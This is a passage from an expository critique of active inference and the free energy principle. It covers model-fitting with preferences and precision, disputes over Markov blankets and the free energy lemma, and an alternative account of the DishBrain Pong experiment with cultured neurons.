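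Suppose a light shows the rat where the food is and is right 75% of the time. The rat gets a reward of 1 for food and 0 for an empty bowl.

| Rule | Finds food on the left | Finds food on the right | Prior for "left" that makes the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the light | 75% | 75% | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Always turn left | 100% | 0% | 0.75 or more |
| Always turn right | 0% | 100% | 0.25 or less |
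| Go against the light | 25% | 25% | None |

A rat that always turns left is doing the best it can if it starts out at least 75% sure that the food is on the left. But no prior makes it sensible to go against the light, because following the light finds more food wherever the food is. With the reward fixed, the theorem doesn't cover a rat that goes against the light.

The first premise therefore requires the theorist to be free to change the reward as well as the belief about states, whereas the theorem varies only the belief. If the reward can change too, going against the light becomes the best rule for a rat that starts with even odds and wants to avoid food. This extra step is easy to miss in active inference, where "prior" can mean either a belief about states or a preference over observations.

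Reward theories have the same problem, since a reward of 1 for every left turn would fit the rat's behaviour just as well. It is a bigger problem for active inference only when its proponents present the lack of a reward function as an advantage.

### Fixing the preferences first

The natural reply is that once a model's preferences are fixed, it makes predictions that could easily prove wrong. A theorist can estimate the preferences in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another.

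In the earlier maze with food, a shock and a cue, an animal that knew where everything was chose food 70% of the time, the neutral middle 25% and the shock 5%. This suggests preferred probabilities in the same proportions. The theorist can then hide the food, give the animal a single move and predict how often it will consult the cue. The next table compares the full score with one that leaves out information gain.

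| Model | Visits to a reliable cue | Visits to a cue that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 44% | 31% |
| Expected surprisal only | 36% | 36% |

It would be evidence against the first model if making the cue less reliable had no effect on how often the animal visits it, and evidence against the second if the effect were large. The test only works if the animal has no later use for the information, because otherwise a reward-seeking planner would value the cue too. Even then, a drop in visits would support the information term but not the practice of writing rewards as probabilities, because a reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus could show the same drop.

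The theorist has to fix the animal's precision as well as its preferences. An animal with preferences of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005 and a precision of one half would have made exactly the same choices as the original animal when it knew where the food was, but it would visit the reliable cue 41% of the time and the unreliable one 34%. The first set of trials can't distinguish the two, so the theorist needs further trials to determine the precision. The theorist also has to settle how far ahead the animal plans, what habits it has and whether it understands the cue. If the theorist can change any of these after seeing the results, a failed prediction is easy to repair.

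Even if a model predicts an animal's behaviour correctly, it may not describe how the animal reasons. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish two readings of such models. On a process reading, the steps of the calculation represent the agent's reasoning, while on an "as if" reading, the calculation is just a way of finding a distribution that describes the agent's behaviour.

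Gottwald and Braun also distinguish two reasons for using a free energy. In active inference, it measures how far beliefs and policies depart from a reference model. Other researchers use it to describe decision-makers with limited resources, who trade expected utility against uncertainty or how far they depart from a default. Both approaches can produce choice probabilities proportional to a prior times an exponential, so an animal whose choices fit that formula might be inferring its actions or coping with limited resources.

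### From steady states to inference

So far the charge has been against models of particular animals, but the free energy principle is a much broader claim. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) apply it to anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state, meaning its statistics stay stable while energy or matter flows through it. They write that any such thing can be construed as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference.

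The derivation begins with an equation for how the state $x$ of a system and its surroundings changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \mathfrak{I}(x) + \omega, \qquad \mathfrak{I}(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the steady-state probability of each state, so $\mathfrak{I}$ is that state's surprisal, and $\omega$ is random noise. The matrix $\Gamma$, which measures the strength of the noise, moves the system towards more probable states. The matrix $Q$ adds *solenoidal flow*, which moves the system between equally probable states, as in an orbit.

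The first part of this assumes very little, as a bath of water shows. Suppose the water settles at around 20 degrees, with random fluctuations of about one degree, and loses a tenth of any excess each minute. At 22 degrees it cools by 0.2 degrees a minute. The equation gives the same number if we treat the temperatures as a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the surprisal at 22 is then 2, $\Gamma$ is 0.1, and the drift is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. Saying that the water "minimises surprisal" means only that it returns to the temperatures where it spends most of its time. The equation was bound to fit, because its probabilities come from the water's own long-run behaviour.

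To get from this to inference, the principle needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. It uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that makes two other sets independent once we know its values. If $\mu$ stands for the internal states, $\eta$ for the external states and $b$ for the blanket, the condition is

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b)$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate it with a burglar alarm that responds to movement and sometimes to power surges. A burglar or a cat can cause the movement. Once we know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't help us predict whether the alarm rang. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes (for the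 movement, the burglar and the cat), its direct effects (the alarm) and the other direct causes of those effects (the power surge).

Friston divides the blanket of a living thing into *sensory states*, which the internal states don't influence directly, and *active states*, which the external states don't influence directly. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the cell surface and the active states those of the filaments beneath it. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so the average internal state can stand for that distribution, as a thermometer reading can stand for a range of likely temperatures. When the blanket changes, the average internal state changes too, and an observer can describe this as updating a belief.

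### Gaps in the derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked the version of this argument that Friston published in 2013. They found that papers on the principle had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, neither of which implies the other. One is based on which states directly influence which others, and the other is the independence condition above.

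The counterexample from Biehl and colleagues has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, and every influence that the first definition permits has the same strength. Yet the external and internal variables remain correlated even when we know the sensory and active ones. Calculated from the paper's matrix, the remaining correlation is about 0.15, whereas a Markov blanket would make it zero. The correlation remains because influence travels around the loop of variables over time, and the present state of the blanket doesn't capture all of it.

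The next problem is with the *free energy lemma*, according to which we can rewrite the motion of the internal and active states as a descent on variational free energy. Rewriting it this way requires a belief about the external states that depends only on the internal states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that have a blanket in both senses but for which no such belief exists. They also showed that where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. The 2013 argument for the two being equal was that the divergence between them had a slope of zero, but this is also true of a divergence that is 50 in every state.

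Friston and colleagues accept some of these points but deny that any is fatal. They concede that early papers left out an assumption, and restrict the principle to blankets that arise when no state is influenced by all the others. They also argue that a constant divergence is harmless, since adding the same amount to free energy everywhere leaves its slopes, and hence the motion, unchanged.

That is a better defence of the equation of motion than of the talk of belief. Suppose that the correct posterior for the outside temperature is always a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that a system's "belief" is the same curve shifted up by 10 degrees. The divergence is 50 in every state, so the system moves exactly as it would if the belief were correct. If a belief can be wrong by 10 degrees without affecting what the system does, we have little reason to attribute that belief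 to it.

Friston and colleagues add that the divergence is not guaranteed to be constant, and that the Bayesian reading holds only on average. They write that self-organisation "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". This is much weaker than saying that living things minimise free energy in order to survive. Later versions also assign the belief to the average or most likely internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues point out that this average or most likely state depends only on the blanket, which makes it unclear whether the inside of the system holds the belief at all.

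### How many systems qualify?

A repaired derivation could still apply to very few things. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) tested the derivation's conditions on about the simplest systems that could meet them, which had linear equations, weak links and random noise.

Exact Markov blankets were rare, though very weak links gave a good approximation. A second condition was more restrictive. To connect the average motion with free energy, the derivation has to remove solenoidal flow between the different groups of states. In these systems, that flow disappears only if every influence between two groups is matched by one in the other direction. The groups then form a chain, in which sensory states affect internal states only through active states, and active states affect external states only through sensory states. Biehl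 and colleagues had found the same chain in one later version of the theory, and they doubted that its two middle groups should still be called "sensory" and "active". Influences between living things and their surroundings are usually unequal, as when the sun warms a plant more than the plant warms the sun.

Aguilera and colleagues consider another step more important. The derivation takes the average rate of change across all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, then treats it as the rate at which the most likely state changes. If many houses have thermometers that read 20 degrees, and half are warming while half are cooling at the same speed, the average rate of change is zero even though every house's temperature is changing. To predict the next hour in any one house, we'd need to know its recent history, which the average leaves out.

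In a simulation with six variables, the path that followed the average flow soon drifted away from the real one. This still happened in a version where the agent could not affect its environment and the noise was a hundredth of its original strength. Proponents can make the weaker claim that systems perform inference only on average. That may be true, but it tells us little about what one animal will do next. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average.

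These results are for linear systems, which are far simpler than animals. Aguilera and colleagues expect the conditions to be harder to meet in more complex systems, but they didn't prove this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that their derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is unsuited to certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths, instead of momentary states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. That could help with the houses, because a path includes the recent history. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, object that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima, but credit the critique with improving the field's understanding of the principle's scope.

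### Boundaries on the map

Even if all the mathematics worked, it would not show whether a Markov blanket is a real boundary, such as a skin or a membrane, or only a feature of a model. Bruineberg and colleagues call the modelling tool a *Pearl blanket* and the supposed physical boundary a *Friston blanket*. They compare the two to the contour lines on a map and the mountains the lines represent.

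Much of the case for real boundaries rests on a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper. Particles moved in a "primordial soup" and affected each other through short-range forces. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and used the network of these influences to identify their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane.

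Bruineberg and colleagues note that we should expect a ring of neighbours when particles affect only what is near them. The result also depended on Friston's choices. He counted electrochemical links but not the mechanical forces between the particles, and a different threshold for counting a link would have produced a different network.

A second example shows that a blanket can be in the wrong place. Motor neurons in a patient's spinal cord can fire because a doctor's hammer taps the knee or because the brain sends a command. Suppose that each cause is present 10% of the time, independently, and that the neurons fire if at least one is present. If we know only that they fired, the probability of a command is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. If we also learn that the hammer struck, the probability falls back to 0.1. Because learning about the hammer changes the probability of a command even when we know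 the neurons fired, the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket, which would make it part of the patient's boundary.

One could answer that the model is too coarse because it leaves out the tendon that the hammer strikes. Adding the tendon does move the hammer out of the blanket, but a still finer model would move the boundary further in, perhaps as far as the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the location of a blanket depends partly on the modeller's choices, so calculating a blanket cannot by itself settle where a mind ends. They do not object to using blankets within a model of what an animal infers.

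Seth and colleagues reply that the contrast is too sharp and that useful tools and real boundaries lie on a continuum. This seems right for a cell membrane, which would appear in almost any reasonable model of the cell. It gives less support to claims about the boundaries of minds or societies, which differ from one reasonable model to another.

### A method or a hypothesis?

Many defenders of the free energy principle would accept that no experiment could refute it. They compare it to Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. The theorem is mathematics, but physicists use it to build theories that experiments can refute. On this view, the principle is likewise a method for writing models of particular systems, and only the models are hypotheses.

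The comparison is fair about logic but less convincing about usefulness. People who calculate orbits or design circuits keep running into conserved quantities, whether or not they set out to use them, but someone studying how a rat's brain stores a map can make a lot of progress without mentioning free energy. A thermostat is also easier to understand as a feedback loop than in terms of free energy. Defenders can answer that a general framework is valuable for comparing very different systems, including machines whose design we don't know yet. That may turn out to be true, but it is mostly undemonstrated so far.

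If the free energy principle holds for everything that persists, it can't imply that any particular thing learns. It would apply even to an organism whose surroundings never changed, which would gain nothing from learning. Any claim about whether or how a given animal learns is therefore a separate hypothesis that could be false. The common statement that an animal learns a model of its world in order to minimise free energy risks making that hypothesis seem as certain as the mathematics.

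Another defence treats the principle as a definition. Physics has no agreed account of what makes something an agent or a belief, and the principle defines both in terms of boundaries and statistics. A definition can't be false, but it can classify things badly. One that puts a person and a flame in the same category needs a further condition to separate them, and that condition then provides most of the account of what makes the person an agent.

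Active inference makes the more specific claim that agents choose between policies by their expected free energy. This doesn't follow from inference alone, so active inference is better regarded as a theory inspired by the free energy principle. On that view, the principle's generality doesn't support active inference, and most criticism of the principle doesn't apply to it. Biehl and colleagues say explicitly that their objections don't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. Aguilera and colleagues agree that such theories don't depend entirely on the principle, but observe that they draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it.

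Engineers can judge active inference by what it adds to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to maximise reward. Early active inference agents stored their models in tables of probabilities, so they could handle only small mazes. Neural networks remove that limit for both approaches, and algorithms developed for one can be used in the other. The remaining difference is mainly that active inference agents seek information, which reinforcement learners can also be made to do with a reward bonus. The probabilistic view helps researchers see how existing methods are related, but it has not produced agents that generally perform better.

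### Neurons that play Pong

Defenders often cite the experiment behind the simulated Pong player as a case where the principle led to something new. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to the game in a system they named DishBrain. According to *Playing Brains*, each culture had about a million cortical cells from embryonic rodents or human stem cells, grown on an array of electrodes. The researchers sent signals about the game to a region of the array they had designated as sensory, and activity in another region moved the paddle.

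Neurons in a dish don't eat or drink, so the researchers had no obvious reward to offer. They used the free energy principle to choose one. The culture received predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. If neurons organise themselves to make their input more predictable, they should come to hit the ball more often.

Kagan and colleagues report apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Further experiments indicated that learning over time depended on structured feedback about the results of the cultures' own activity. The prediction that the cultures would improve was risky, since they could easily have failed to. Nobody could have worked out which stimulation to use from a theory that takes rewards as given.

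The result supports a hypothesis about neurons more than it supports the principle. If the cultures had learned nothing, a defender of the principle could have said that they had a different model of their input, or that their steady state didn't include playing Pong. The simulated player isn't an independent test, because Friston and colleagues built it after the experiment.

Other theories can also accommodate the improvement. A reinforcement theorist could say that unpredictable stimulation acts as a punishment, but without independent evidence this would be another redescription. A simpler possibility is that irregular stimulation disrupts whatever pattern of activity came before it, while regular stimulation does not.

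Suppose a culture is always in one of two patterns, and hits the ball 60% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After a hit it keeps its pattern, and after a miss it picks one of the two at random. It misses more often in the worse pattern, so it is more likely to leave that pattern, and in the long run it spends 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 64% of its time in the better one. Its hit rate rises from 45%, when both patterns are equally likely, to 49%. The culture improves without predicting anything or preferring one input to another. It doesn't need to feel anything either, so longer rallies are poor evidence for the "sentience" in the paper's title, if that word has its everyday meaning.

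An experimenter would have to vary predictability and disruption independently to separate the two explanations. After each miss, one group of cultures could receive a strong burst that was identical every time, and another group could receive the same pulses in a new order each time. If neurons avoid unpredictability as such, only the second group should keep improving once the first has had time to learn its burst. If the improvement comes from disruption, and both bursts scramble the activity equally, the two groups should improve about equally.
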